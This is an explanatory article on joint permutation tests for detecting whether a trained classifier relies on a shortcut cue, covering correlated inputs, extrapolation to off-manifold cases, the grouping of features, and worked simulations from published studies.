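# Shuffling correlated inputs together to test whether a model relies on a shortcut cue

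## What the test does and what it assumes

A machine-learning classifier learns from labelled examples, such as photographs marked "dog" or "cat", or patient records with a diagnosis. It then predicts the label of a new case from its inputs, which are the information it receives about that case. Training favours any rule that reproduces the labels, whether or not the rule makes sense. If an incidental property of the inputs is correlated with the label, the model can use that property and still look accurate until it is tested on cases where the correlation doesn't hold. Joint permutation tests whether a trained model depends on such a property. It takes all the inputs that carry the suspected property, shuffles them together across the test cases, and measures how much worse the model's answers become.

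Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, produced the problem on purpose. They took 4,800 photographs each of cats and dogs, put a translucent watermark on 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs, and trained image classifiers on them. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen dog a higher "dog" score than a randomly chosen cat (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The classifiers scored 0.92 on new photographs with the same watermark pattern, but 0.79 on photographs where half of each class had the watermark. Classifiers trained on such balanced photographs scored 0.89 on the same balanced test. The first classifiers had therefore used the watermark, even though the animal was visible in every photograph.

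The watermark is a *shortcut cue*, an input signal that predicts the label in the available data but is not the evidence that the makers want the model to use. A *proxy* is an input that carries information about another variable, so a model can use that variable without receiving it. If most of the dog pictures had come from one photo agency, the watermark would be a proxy for the agency. A postcode can be a proxy for race. *Reliance* is how much a fixed model's loss rises when the inputs that carry the cue stop carrying information about the label. The loss is the tester's chosen measure of how wrong the model is. If the loss is the share of wrong answers, a reliance of 0.10 means ten more errors in every hundred cases.

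Many explanation tools draw heat maps over an image to mark the pixels that supposedly mattered, but these maps can't distinguish a salient patch from one the model depends on. Clark's group tried five such methods. All five highlighted the watermark, and about as strongly for classifiers to which it had given no information, including ones trained without watermarks. Measuring loss avoids this problem but has others.

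### The procedure

The *cue group*, or G, is the set of inputs that carry the cue, and the *remaining inputs* are all the others. In a table, G is a set of columns. In a photograph, G could be a region or an overlay, and the tester then needs a way to transfer it from one picture to another.

1. Fix the model. Nothing in the test changes its parameters.
2. Take held-out data, meaning labelled cases that played no part in training, and record the model's average loss on them.
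3. Choose G.
4. Draw one random permutation of the case numbers. With five cases it might be 3, 5, 1, 2, 4.
5. Move all the columns of G by that one permutation. Case 1 now has the cue group of case 3, case 2 has that of case 5, and so on. Each case keeps its own label and its own remaining inputs.
6. Run the model on the altered cases and subtract the loss of step 2 from the new loss.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 with fresh permutations and average the differences.

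Because any case can receive the cue group of any other, whatever their remaining inputs, this basic version is an *unconditional* permutation.

Step 5 keeps each label with the inputs that were not shuffled, which assumes that the label still fits them. This is reasonable for the watermark, since a photograph of a dog is still a photograph of a dog after its watermark is moved to another image. It would be unreasonable if G contained part of what makes the label true. For example, if shuffling swapped the animals' heads, some of the labels would no longer fit the pictures, and the extra errors would reflect lost evidence rather than reliance on a shortcut.

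In symbols, with f for the model, L for the loss, Y for the label and E for the average over all cases that could occur:

$$\text{reliance}(G) = E\,L\big(f(X'_G, X_{-G}),\, Y\big) \;-\; E\,L\big(f(X),\, Y\big)$$

Here X is the full set of inputs, X₋G the remaining inputs, and X′G an independent copy of the cue group. The copy has the same distribution as the real group, including the relations among its inputs, but is independent of the label and of everything outside the group. Shuffling takes little computation and closely approximates such a copy. A random permutation leaves on average one case in its old place, so with n cases the estimate is scaled by (n − 1)/n, which makes it 0.1% too small for a thousand cases.

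*All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) removes even this small bias by pairing every case's cue group with every other case's remaining inputs or, where that takes too long, by swapping the cue groups between two halves of the sample. It also recommends dividing the loss after switching by the loss before, rather than taking the difference. A ratio of 1 then means no reliance, and a ratio of 2 means that the loss doubles. The choice between ratio and difference matters when models differ in accuracy. A rise from 1% to 3% wrong answers gives a ratio of 3, while a rise from 20% to 40% gives a ratio of only 2 but adds ten times as many errors.

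The difference can be negative, and the ratio below 1, either by chance in a small sample or because the model uses the group backwards, treating an input as a sign of the label when it is a sign against it. Fisher and colleagues point out that models that do this are usually poor, because in many settings another model does at least as well without relying on the input.

Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026), in *xplainfi*, a description of a software package for tests of this family, recommend repeating the shuffle several times to steady the estimate. Repetition averages out only the randomness of the shuffle. To account for the chance involved in which cases landed in the test set, the tester has to look at how much the loss differences vary from case to case. Burk and colleagues also separate questions about one fitted model from questions about the learning method or about the world. Joint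 permutation as set out here answers only the question about the fitted model, and another model with the same accuracy may rely on G far more, or not at all.

### Why the inputs move as one block

The method began with single inputs. A random forest is a model made of many decision trees that vote, each grown on a random resample of the training cases. In *Random Forests* (2001), Breiman took the cases left out of each tree's resample, shuffled the values of one variable among them, ran them down the tree, and recorded how much the forest's error rate rose. In one example, the forest classified 435 members of Congress as Republicans or Democrats from their votes on 16 issues. Shuffling the votes on one particular issue tripled the error, and a forest that used only that issue did about as well as the forest that used all 16.

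Breiman, who called the whole approach "only a beginning", also noticed that a variable can look important even when it adds little to what another variable provides. In data on diabetes, scrambling one variable made it look important, yet adding it to the strongest variable lowered the error only from 29.7% to 29.4%. He explained this by imagining two identical variables. A random forest picks each about equally often, so scrambling either one raises the error by the same amount, even though the forest needs only one of them.

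Overlap between inputs can also hide a model's reliance on a cue. Suppose a binary cue agrees with the label in 95% of cases in both classes, and the two classes are equally common. The data contain the cue in three identical columns, and the model uses only the majority vote of those columns, so it is right 95% of the time. If one column is shuffled, the other two still outvote it and no answer changes. Shuffling each column separately therefore gives a reliance of zero every time, even though the model uses nothing but the shortcut. Shuffling all three together makes the vote unrelated to the label, so accuracy drops from 95% to 50%, a reliance of 0.45.

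Majority voting is an extreme case, but milder ones are common. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, give the example of a model that returns the average of two identical inputs, which exactly equals the target. If the inputs have variance 1 and the loss is squared error, shuffling one input raises the loss by 0.5, and shuffling both together raises it by 2. Adding the two individual scores gives 1, half the increase from shuffling both together.

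Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2014), in *Grouped variable importance with random forests*, extended the measure from single variables to groups. They apply the same random permutation to every variable in the group, which preserves the joint distribution within the group but breaks its link with the label and all other inputs. They also worked out when a group's score equals the sum of its members' scores. If a model matches the true average of the outcome and is the sum of two parts, one that depends only on the group G and one that depends only on the remaining inputs, then G's score under squared error is twice the variance of G's part. For two inputs with variance 1 that the model simply adds, the group's score is 4(1 + r), where r is their correlation, while each input alone scores 2. The group's score therefore equals the sum, 4, when r = 0. It rises to 7.6 when r = 0.9 and falls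 to 0.4 when r = −0.9, because the two inputs then nearly cancel and their total hardly varies.

*Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (Au, Herbinger and colleagues, 2021) draws on this work to define the score for any model and any loss, using the formula above.

Shuffling the columns with one shared permutation matters even when separate permutations would give the same accuracy. In the three-column example, three separate shuffles also bring accuracy down to 50%. But the columns are identical in the real data, and separate shuffles turn them into independent coin tosses, which disagree in 75% of cases. The majority vote still gives a clear answer when the columns disagree, but a trained model might return anything.

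The test depends on step 3, the choice of G, because the score describes the cue only as far as the tester listed the right columns. If two of the three copies are left out of G, the test can't detect the shortcut. If G includes a column of genuine evidence, the score mixes proper use with improper use. Tests of whether an input is a proxy have the same problem. Raskutti and colleagues ask whether a single input gives any information about the protected attribute, such as race, beyond what all the other inputs give. If two columns encode the attribute equally well, each passes because the other already contains the same information, and only a test of both columns together would detect them.

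### What a zero or nonzero score implies

Suppose a model always returns the same output for the same input. If it ignores G, shuffling G leaves every output unchanged, and the reliance is exactly zero in every repetition. A single nonzero difference, however small, therefore shows that G affects the output for at least some inputs. If the model has a random element, such as a language model that samples its words, the loss varies a little from run to run even when the inputs stay the same, so the score must be reliably nonzero to show that G has an effect.

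Shuffling can produce a positive score entirely from combinations of inputs that never occur in real data. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives an example. An input x₁ follows a standard normal distribution, a second input x₂ always equals x₁, and the outcome Y is standard normal and independent of both. The model returns x₁ − x₂, which is zero on every input that can occur, so its squared error is the variance of Y, which is 1. Shuffling x₁ alone gives x₁ − x₂ a variance of 2 and raises the loss from 1 to 3. The result is a reliance of 2 on an input that carries no information about the outcome, in a model whose output never varies on real data. If G contains both inputs, the shuffle keeps them equal, the model still returns zero, and the score is zero.

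A nonzero score can also be genuine even when the cue has little predictive value by itself. In another example from Ewald and colleagues, x₁ and x₂ are independent coin tosses and the label is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. A perfect model needs both inputs, so shuffling x₁ reduces its accuracy from 100% to 50%, even though x₁ alone predicts nothing and the shuffle creates no unusual combinations. The test measures how much the model loses without G, including anything G contributes only in combination with other inputs.

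A score of zero is harder to interpret than a nonzero score, because the score is an average and opposite effects can cancel. In the watermark example, suppose that half the photographs are indoors and half outdoors, with the watermark on 80% of dogs and 20% of cats in both settings. Outdoors, a model answers "dog" when there is a watermark and "cat" when there isn't, and indoors it does the opposite. It is right 80% of the time outdoors and 20% of the time indoors, or 50% overall. After the shuffle it is right 50% of the time in each setting, so its overall accuracy is unchanged. The reliance score is therefore zero, although the watermark and the setting together determine every answer. Separate scores for each setting (0.30 outdoors, −0.30 indoors) would reveal the reliance, and so would a count of the answers that changed.

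The example is contrived, and cancellation requires the cue to hurt the model on part of the data, which training tends to correct. But Raskutti and colleagues find the same weakness in several importance measures. A partial dependence curve, for instance, plots a model's average output as one input varies. If a model multiplies two independent inputs and one of them averages zero, the curve for the other is flat, however strongly the output depends on it.

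A score of zero can also have other causes. If the loss is the share of wrong answers, it doesn't change when a model's confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.6, because the confidence stays above 0.5. A loss based on the predicted probabilities would detect the drop. If all the test cases have the same value of the cue, shuffling doesn't change it. A zero score also doesn't prove that the cue is absent from the data. Ewald and colleagues describe an outcome whose spread depends on an input while its average does not. The best possible model under squared error predicts only the average, so it ignores that input and scores zero on it. A model trained with a different loss could pick up the same signal.

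### Why the cue and the evidence go together

The shuffle makes the cue group independent of the remaining inputs. In the situations the test is meant for, the two are almost never independent in reality, because the shortcut cue and the genuine evidence both track the label and so are generally correlated with each other. The altered cases therefore tend not to look like ordinary cases, which causes much of the difficulty with the test.

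Suppose the cue agrees with the label 95% of the time, as before, and a genuine feature agrees with the label 90% of the time. Suppose also that the two are independent within each class, so that among cases with the same label, a wrong cue makes a wrong feature neither more nor less likely. The cue and the feature disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens in 0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 14% of real cases. After the shuffle, the cue is random and equally likely to indicate either class, so they disagree in 50% of cases.

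| Cue | Genuine feature | Real cases | Shuffled cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 85.5% | 45% |
| right | wrong | 9.5% | 5% |
| wrong | right | 4.5% | 45% |
| wrong | wrong | 0.5% | 5% |

Shuffling makes the combination of a wrong cue and a right feature ten times as common. A model that follows the cue whenever the two disagree is right in 95% of real cases, and no rule that uses these two inputs can do better. On the shuffled cases it is right 50% of the time. A model that follows the genuine feature is right 90% of the time before and after shuffling. The test therefore separates the two models clearly, with a reliance of 0.45 for the first and zero for the second. These scores don't predict how much accuracy a model would lose in a new setting. If the cue agreed with the label 85% of the time instead of 95%, the cue-following model's accuracy would fall by ten points rather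 than 45.

The score also depends heavily on how the model behaves where cue and evidence conflict, a region that supplied about one in seven training cases. With two binary inputs, that is plenty to learn from. With dozens of inputs, or with continuous ones, the region can be nearly empty, in which case the training data provide almost no information about what the model should do there.

Ewald and colleagues prove that if G is independent of the remaining inputs within each class, a nonzero score implies that G is associated with the label. If G met this condition but had no association with the label, it would be independent of the label and the remaining inputs jointly. Shuffling G would then leave the distribution of cases unchanged, and the score would be zero. The result does not cover the model x₁ − x₂, because its two inputs are identical in every case. Real data may not meet the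 condition either. A watermark that somebody assigns at random within each class meets it, but a watermark from one photographer's studio does not, because it appears together with the studio's lighting and furniture.

### Rare combinations and impossible ones

The objection that shuffling creates unrealistic inputs covers several situations. Mase, Owen and Seiler (2022), in *Variable importance without impossible data*, distinguish inputs that are unlikely, physically impossible and logically impossible. A defendant who is the youngest in a data set and has the most prior arrests is unlikely. A patient whose systolic blood pressure (the peak of each heartbeat) is lower than their diastolic pressure (between beats) is physically impossible. A person who left high school before being born, or who lives in both Idaho and Los Angeles County, is logically impossible. *On Shapley value for measuring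 importance of dependent inputs* (2016) gives another example, a male sea turtle bearing eggs.

For a test of shortcuts, the important distinction is between rare inputs and impossible ones. Only one cat in five has a watermark in the photographs of Clark and colleagues, but a picture of such a cat still has a correct answer. If the model calls it a dog, that is a real mistake, and the model will repeat it whenever such a picture turns up. A high score that comes from rare cases is therefore a finding about the model, although the score counts those cases more heavily than their frequency warrants. An egg-bearing male turtle cannot exist, so it has no correct weight, and no user will ever see the model's prediction for it. A high score that comes from such inputs is no reason to distrust the model on real turtles.

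Inputs of both kinds are usually called *off-manifold*, meaning that they combine values in ways the real process never or almost never produces. The model has to *extrapolate* on these inputs, so its output reflects the learning method more than anything the model learned. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) warns that permutation can therefore be highly misleading when inputs depend on one another.

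In most data, it is hard to tell rare inputs from impossible ones. Mase and colleagues note that no method reliably finds the exact limits of the possible inputs, although some programs flag unusual ones. They also describe an attack that other researchers demonstrated on two popular explanation tools, both of which mix inputs from different cases. These tools can rate an algorithm as fair even if it treats people unfairly on all real inputs, as long as it treats them fairly on synthetic ones. The same attack would work against an unconditional shuffle whenever the altered cases are easy to recognise, so off-manifold inputs can hide a model's reliance on a shortcut as well as falsely suggest it.

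Other tests avoid such inputs to varying degrees, but each measures something slightly different. *Conditional permutation* shuffles G only among cases whose other inputs are similar, or shuffles only the part of G that those inputs do not predict. *Refitting* trains a new model without G and compares its loss with the original's. A *matched test set* contains only real cases, selected so that the cue no longer predicts the label.

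## A simulation with two correlated inputs

Simulated data can show how far off-manifold inputs distort a score, because the experimenter sets what each input contributes. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) used ten inputs, only two of which were ever correlated. A later version, *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, adds Siyu Zhou as an author and repeats the simulation. Both versions shuffle one input at a time, as Breiman did, but the design is simple enough to work out what would happen if the two correlated inputs were shuffled together as one block.

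### Ten inputs with known coefficients

Each input is uniform, meaning that all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely. The outcome is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a little noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1:

$$y = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5 + 0\,x_6 + 0.5\,x_7 + 0.8\,x_8 + 1.2\,x_9 + 1.5\,x_{10} + \varepsilon$$

The inputs x₃ to x₁₀ are independent of one another and of x₁ and x₂. In one version of the data, x₁ and x₂ are also independent. In the other, they are correlated through a Gaussian copula with parameter 0.9, which converts two correlated normal variables to percentiles, so both inputs stay uniform but tend to be high or low together.

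Hooker and Mentch trained a random forest, a small neural network (one layer of 20 hidden units) and a linear regression on 2,000 observations. They then shuffled each input in turn and ranked the ten inputs by score, from 1 (least important) to 10. They measured the loss on the training data, and for the forests they also computed Breiman's version on left-out cases. They report averages over 50 simulated data sets, but the caption of the chart with the main result gives ten models. The later version of the paper has the same mismatch.

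Ranked by coefficient from least to most important, the irrelevant x₆ should come first, followed by x₇ and x₈, then the five inputs with coefficient 1, and finally x₉ and x₁₀. The five tied inputs share ranks 4 to 8, so each should have an average rank of 6. When all inputs were independent, all three kinds of model produced this order. At correlation 0.9, the linear models still did, but the forests and neural networks ranked x₁ and x₂ above x₃, x₄ and x₅, which have the same coefficient. They often ranked x₁ and x₂ above x₉ too, although its coefficient is larger, at 1.2.

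In a second experiment, Hooker and Mentch lowered the coefficients of x₁ and x₂ to 0.8, so that their correct average rank was 4, and varied both the correlation and the sample size. In small samples, even weak correlations pushed the pair above inputs with coefficient 1. Larger samples corrected this error for weak correlations. For strong correlations, the pair's rank fell as the sample grew to 5,000, but never below 5. Someone using these scores to select inputs could therefore keep both correlated inputs and discard a stronger predictor.

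### Why shuffled points mislead the model

A smaller example shows how this happens. The outcome is now x₁ plus noise and doesn't depend on x₂, but the two inputs are again correlated at 0.9. Hooker and Mentch trained a random forest on 200 such points and repeated this 100 times. When x₂ is plotted against x₁, the real points lie in a band along the diagonal from the bottom left to the top right. Shuffling x₂ spreads them over the whole square. The copula implies that the two corners where one input is above 0.8 and the other below 0.2 contain 8% of the shuffled points, but fewer than one in 100,000 of the real points.

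A decision tree divides the square into rectangles and predicts, within each, the average outcome of the training points there. A rectangle that covers an empty corner has to extend until it includes some training points, which may be far away. For example, a real case might have x₁ and x₂ both at 0.1 and an outcome of about 0.1. If the shuffle changes x₂ to 0.9, the case moves to the empty top left corner. The correct prediction is still 0.1, because x₂ has no effect. In some trees, the rectangle around this corner extends down to points where x₁ is small, and the prediction is about 0.1. In others, it extends right to points where x₁ is large, and the prediction is about 0.9. If one tree in four predicts 0.9 and the rest predict 0.1, the forest's average prediction is 0.3, which raises the squared error and makes x₂ look important.

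The trees also split on x₂ because it predicts the outcome nearly as well as x₁ wherever there are real data, and because the algorithm considers only a random subset of the inputs at each split. The true contours of the function are vertical lines, since only x₁ matters. The forest's contours are approximately vertical inside the diagonal band but turn diagonal outside it.

This explains the score of an irrelevant input, but in the ten-input simulation both correlated inputs matter and both score too high. Hooker and Mentch add that two inputs that rise and fall together carry a stronger joint signal, so the trees split on at least one of them more often.

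Neural networks fail in another way. Hooker and Mentch trained 100 of them on the two-input data, and their predictions varied much more from network to network outside the band than inside it. Errors in either direction increase squared error, so this scatter also raises the score. The linear model avoids the problem because it extends the same plane into the empty corners, and in this simulation the plane is correct there too. The distortion therefore requires both correlated inputs and a flexible model, which often occur together in practice.

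With real variables, the combinations in the empty corners can be impossible as well as rare. Hooker and Mentch give the example of a model that receives a person's sex and whether they are pregnant. If the data contain as many men as women and a tester shuffles only pregnancy status, the model has to make predictions for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women, and no training case constrains its predictions for the pregnant men.

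The objection is weaker for a test of shortcuts than for Hooker and Mentch's purpose, which is to learn how much each input matters in the true relationship. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* separates this aim from an audit of one fixed model. A fixed forest that splits on x₂ depends on x₂ even though the outcome does not, so a nonzero score is correct. The size of the score is misleading, however, because much of it comes from input combinations for which the forest will never have to make a real prediction.

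### What moving the pair as a block repairs

Suppose instead that the cue group contains both x₁ and x₂. Shuffling them together keeps each real pair intact, and in the ten-input simulation the pair is independent of the other eight inputs, so the altered inputs have the same distribution as the real ones. The shuffle breaks only the link between the pair and the outcome. The model never has to predict in a region without data, so its score no longer includes the effects of extrapolation.

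Similarly, no pregnant men appear if sex and pregnancy status are shuffled together. But if another column that depends on sex, such as prostate disease, stays in place, the shuffle produces impossible patients again. More generally, a model may behave differently on shuffled inputs than on real ones, so a test that finds no reliance on the cue does not prove that the model ignores it.

Neither version of the paper shuffles the pair together in a fixed model, so the claim that doing so corrects the ten-input simulation is inferred from the simulation's design. Gregorutti and colleagues ran a similar experiment, using random forests trained on 1,000 cases and groups of up to 16 variables, correlated at 0.9. They intended only one variable in the group to matter. The single scores added up to well above the group score, because forests tend to overrate irrelevant variables that are correlated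 with a relevant one. The group score stayed the same as the group grew from 2 variables to 16, as it should when the extra variables contribute nothing. The covariances they print for this experiment are inconsistent with each other, so the pattern is more reliable than any exact figure.

### What a group score measures

Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguish two difficulties with dependent inputs, extrapolation and attribution (dividing credit for information that several inputs share). Shuffling a group of inputs together prevents extrapolation caused by relations inside the group, but it doesn't show how to divide credit within the group.

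The scores for the true function in the ten-input simulation show what this means. Under squared error, the score of an input or a group is twice the variance of its part of the function, as in the earlier example of two added inputs. The variance of a uniform input is 1/12, so shuffling x₁ alone costs 2/12, or 0.17, whatever its correlation with x₂. Shuffling the pair costs (1 + r)/3, where r is the correlation between the two inputs. (The copula parameter of 0.9 gives an r of 0.89.)

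| What the tester shuffles | Rise in squared error, correlation 0 | Rise in squared error, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ alone | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| x₁₀ alone | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| x₁ and x₂, by separate permutations | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| x₁ and x₂, as one block | 0.33 | 0.63 |

Shuffling the two inputs together gives a score of 0.33 when their correlation is 0, which is the sum of the two single scores. At a correlation of 0.9, the joint score is 0.63, although the function and its coefficients are the same. When the inputs are correlated, the shuffle often replaces two low values with two high ones, and both changes push the prediction in the same direction. This raises the joint score because squared error penalises one large error more than two small ones. Hooker and Mentch therefore call the joint score "not recoverable" from the scores of single inputs.

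Group scores are therefore hard to compare. The pair ranks below x₁₀ when its members are independent and well above it when they are correlated. If a hospital tested the model on its own patients, and the pair was less correlated in them than in the original data, the pair's reliance score could fall from 0.63 towards 0.33 even though the model had not changed.

The gap between single scores and the group score widens as a cue spreads over more columns. In another experiment by Gregorutti and colleagues, all the variables in the group matter equally and are correlated at 0.9. Their formula for linear models gives two such variables a total score of 0.90 when they are shuffled one at a time and a group score of 1.71 when they are shuffled as a block. With sixteen variables, the total falls to 0.12 and the group score rises to 1.79. The random forests in the experiment followed the same pattern.

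Correlation can also make the group score smaller than the single scores, as in the earlier example of two inputs that nearly cancel. *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models* (2025) gives an example, for models that add up one curve per input, of two inputs with similar values but conflicting effects. If x₂ had a coefficient of −1 in the ten-input simulation, each member of the pair would still score 0.17 alone, but the group would score only 0.04. The group score is the useful one for a shortcut test, because the two inputs together hardly change the prediction on real cases.

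A group score also can't identify which member of the group the model uses. A function that ignored x₂ and gave x₁ a coefficient of 1.95 would also score 0.63. Maasland, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Models via Pairwise permutations algorithm*, tried to derive single-input scores from pair scores. They turned the ten-input simulation into a classification task, shuffled each sufficiently correlated pair together, retrained the model, and gave every input a weighted average of its own score and those of its pairs. The method ranked the inputs correctly when x₁ and x₂ were correlated and had equal coefficients. When they correlated x₁ with the irrelevant x₆ instead, x₁ lost importance and x₆ gained it. The method in effect divides a pair's credit evenly, even when only one of the two inputs matters.

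This matters mainly when the group includes genuine evidence as well as shortcut cues. If every input in the group is part of the shortcut, the tester only wants to know whether the model uses any of them.

### Forming groups from correlations

Testers can choose which inputs to shuffle together using the data or what they already know about the inputs. Prior knowledge is sometimes enough, as in work on numerical representations of speech. *Asymmetric Correspondence Learning for Lexical and Style Embeddings* (2026) sorts acoustic measurements into named groups and shuffles each group with one shared permutation. Shuffling the measurements separately would create recordings with both high and low pitch features.

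When a model has dozens of inputs with no obvious categories, researchers often group them by correlation. A common method is to compute rank correlations between all pairs of inputs, merge the most similar inputs step by step into a tree, and cut the tree at some height to form the groups. *A New Perspective on Galactic Evolution* (2026) does this for the inputs of a model that estimates the distances of galaxies, cutting at 0.5 on the tree's distance scale.

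Gouveia, Silva and Amancio (2026), in *Auditing automated research assessment*, use a stricter rule. They trained models to predict the level of Brazilian research grants from applicants' CVs, to find out which official criteria carry any signal. They first put measurements of the same attribute in different periods into one block, such as publications in the last five years and in the five years before. They then merged blocks into groups to maximize the total correlation within groups, requiring a correlation of at least 0.6 between every two blocks in a group. As the correlation between two blocks, they used the highest correlation between any member of one and any member of the other. They chose this generous measure to avoid discarding a criterion merely because another one duplicated it.

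One of the resulting groups contains the years since a researcher's doctorate, the number of master's students supervised, and service on examination boards. This grouping is reasonable for Gouveia and colleagues' purpose, but it would be a problem if the concern were that a model rewards seniority instead of merit. Shuffling the group would also remove the information about supervision, which the official rules count as merit, so a high score would not show whether the model had used seniority or supervision.

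This problem is probably common in tests for shortcuts. In the earlier example, the cue is right in 95% of cases and the genuine feature in 90%, and their correlation is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A threshold of 0.6 would therefore allow both in the same group, even though they are related only through the label.

Measuring correlation among cases with the same label avoids this mistake. In the example, the cue and the feature have zero correlation within each class, so they go into separate groups, while exact copies of the cue remain perfectly correlated and go into the same group. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026) group inputs this way in *Correcting Variable Importance Scored by Random Forests*, although they then remove inputs and retrain the forest rather than shuffle. They compare two ways to form the groups. One divides all inputs into separate clusters, and the other lists each input's correlated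 partners, so the lists can overlap.

The clusters sometimes left out a correlated input. In data on wheat kernels, groove length is correlated with kernel length, area and perimeter, but clustering grouped it only with kernel length. Area and perimeter stayed in the model and partly made up for the loss of groove length, whose score remained low. The overlapping lists included all three correlated inputs and raised the score substantially. Lists also seem better suited to a shortcut test, which starts from one suspected cue and doesn't require dividing up all the other inputs.

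Grouping inputs by correlation requires a threshold, whichever measure of correlation is used. In *Hierarchical Variable Importance with Statistical Control for Medical Data-Based Prediction*, Paillard, Collas and colleagues (2025) write that the choice of clustering method and settings has a critical effect on the result but "no obvious solution". They avoid choosing a single threshold by using a form of conditional permutation to test every group in the clustering tree, from single inputs up to the whole set. For brain scans divided into 116 regions, they test 231 nested groups. A group counts as important only if all the larger groups that contain it do too. The tree shows how small a group can become before its signal disappears, but a significant result for a group doesn't show which of its members are responsible.

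Some inputs can be grouped without a threshold because they are computed from one another. Sadeghi and Karami (2026), in *Feature redundancy, redshift, and class-prior effects in SDSS-WISE photometric classification*, trained models to sort 3.65 million objects into galaxies, quasars and stars. Three of their inputs describe an object's apparent size: its radius, the logarithm of the radius, and a compactness measure that is essentially one divided by the radius. These belong in one group because they contain the same information, and the importance assigned to any one of them is largely arbitrary. Across 30 resamples of the training data, one common importance ranking placed the logarithm of the radius about 12th of 25 inputs on average, give or take nine places. Redshift (the stretching of an object's light by the expansion of the universe) is outside this group and accounts for 80.1% of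 the permutation importance. A model trained without redshift still scored 0.9551 on a measure of accuracy averaged over the three classes, compared with 0.9834 for a model trained with it, so the other inputs can replace most of what redshift provides.

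## Two groups that carry the same signal

As the redshift example suggests, a model can rely heavily on inputs that it could mostly do without. Au and colleagues simulated an extreme case in which two groups of inputs are almost identical. Shuffling one group makes the trained model much worse, but a new model trained without that group performs as well as the original did before shuffling.

### Three groups of ten inputs

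The simulation has 1,000 cases and starts from two hidden variables, U and V, which are independent and standard normal. The model never receives U or V directly. It receives thirty inputs in three groups of ten. Each input in the first group, G1, is a copy of U with random noise added in 10% of the cases. The second group, G2, is a copy of G1 with a tiny amount of further noise. The inputs of the third group, G3, are copies of V with the same kind of noise as in G1. The target is

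$$Y = 2U + V + \varepsilon$$

where ε is a little noise. If U were a shortcut cue, both G1 and G2 would carry it, and a tester who knew only about G1 would leave G2 in place.

Au and colleagues trained a support vector machine with a radial kernel, a flexible model that bases each prediction on how similar the new case is to the training cases. They computed five scores for each group, all as differences in squared error, and averaged them over ten splits of the data into training and test cases. The numbers in brackets are the scores that a simple linear model, described below, would get, and do not come from their study.

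| Score | G1 | G2 | G3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the group | 2.64 (2) | 2.57 (2) | 1.75 (2) |
| Shuffle everything except the group | 6.04 (6) | 5.90 (6) | 1.76 (2) |
| Shapley share | 4.12 (4) | 4.01 (4) | 1.54 (2) |
| Refit without the group | −0.01 (0) | 0.00 (0) | 1.01 (1) |
| Refit with only the group | 3.93 (4) | 3.93 (4) | 0.58 (1) |

The joint permutation test in the first row shows that the model relies on all three groups. The fourth row seems to contradict this, because a new model trained without G1 is as accurate as the original.

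### Why one copy gets so little of the credit

The linear model behind the bracketed numbers splits U equally between its two copies. It averages the inputs within each of G1, G2 and G3, then adds the three averages. Because the noise in the copies is small, the first two averages are each close to U and the third is close to V, so the prediction is about U + U + V, as it should be.

Shuffling G1 replaces one of the two U terms with the value from another case, U′. The prediction is then wrong by U′ − U, which has variance 2, so the squared error rises by 2. Shuffling G3 makes the prediction wrong by V′ − V, which also raises the squared error by 2. If G1 and G2 are shuffled together as one block, both U terms change and the error is 2U′ − 2U, which has variance 8.

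The linear model therefore gets the same score for G1 as for G3, even though its reliance on U is four times its reliance on V. A tester who suspected U and listed only the columns of G1 would find a quarter of the true reliance. More generally, if a linear model divides a cue equally among k copies and the tester shuffles m of them together, the score is (m/k)² of the score for shuffling all k. With ten copies, shuffling nine gives 81% of the full score, and shuffling one gives 1%.

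A model may not split its weight equally between G1 and G2. A model that put all its weight on G2 would score zero when the tester shuffled G1 and 8 when the tester shuffled G2. The tester can't tell in advance which copy a model will rely on more, and two models trained on the same data could split their weight differently.

Copies of the cue outside the group are probably the main reason that joint permutation understates reliance. A tester who doesn't know everything about the data can easily miss a copy, whereas the cancellation described earlier, where a cue helps in some cases and hurts in others, requires an unusual model. The error is also hard to notice, because a score of 2 looks like a valid measurement.

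### Shuffling everything except the group

Au and colleagues also define a group-only score, which reverses the test. The tester first shuffles all the inputs together, so that each case receives the complete inputs of another case, and records the loss. The tester then restores the group's original values, leaves everything else shuffled, and records the loss again. The group-only score is the drop in loss.

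For the linear model, shuffling everything makes the prediction wrong by 2U′ + V′ − 2U − V, which has variance 10. Restoring G1 corrects one of the two U terms, leaving an error of U′ − U + V′ − V, which has variance 4. The group-only score for G1 is therefore 10 − 4 = 6, and Au and colleagues found 6.04.

G1 scores 6 by this method and 2 by ordinary shuffling because restoring the first copy of U reduces squared error more than restoring the second. With both copies shuffled, the error from U is 8. Restoring one copy lowers it to 2, a gain of 6, and restoring the other lowers it to 0, a gain of 2. The group-only score measures the gain from restoring G1 first, and the ordinary score measures the gain from restoring it second, so neither measures the total reliance on U.

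Shapley shares, a way to divide a joint payoff in game theory, account for both possibilities. Each group's share is its average gain over every order in which the groups could return. For the linear model, the shares are 4, 4 and 2, which add up to the total of 10.

Au and colleagues don't report how much performance drops when G1 and G2 are shuffled as one block, but the drop can be calculated from their published scores because Shapley shares always add up to the total. The three measured shares add up to 9.67, which is the drop from shuffling everything. Restoring G3 alone recovers 1.76 of this, so shuffling G1 and G2 together while G3 stays in place must lower performance by 9.67 − 1.76 = 7.91, close to the predicted 8. In the real support vector machine, then, shuffling G1 alone reveals about a third of the reliance on U.

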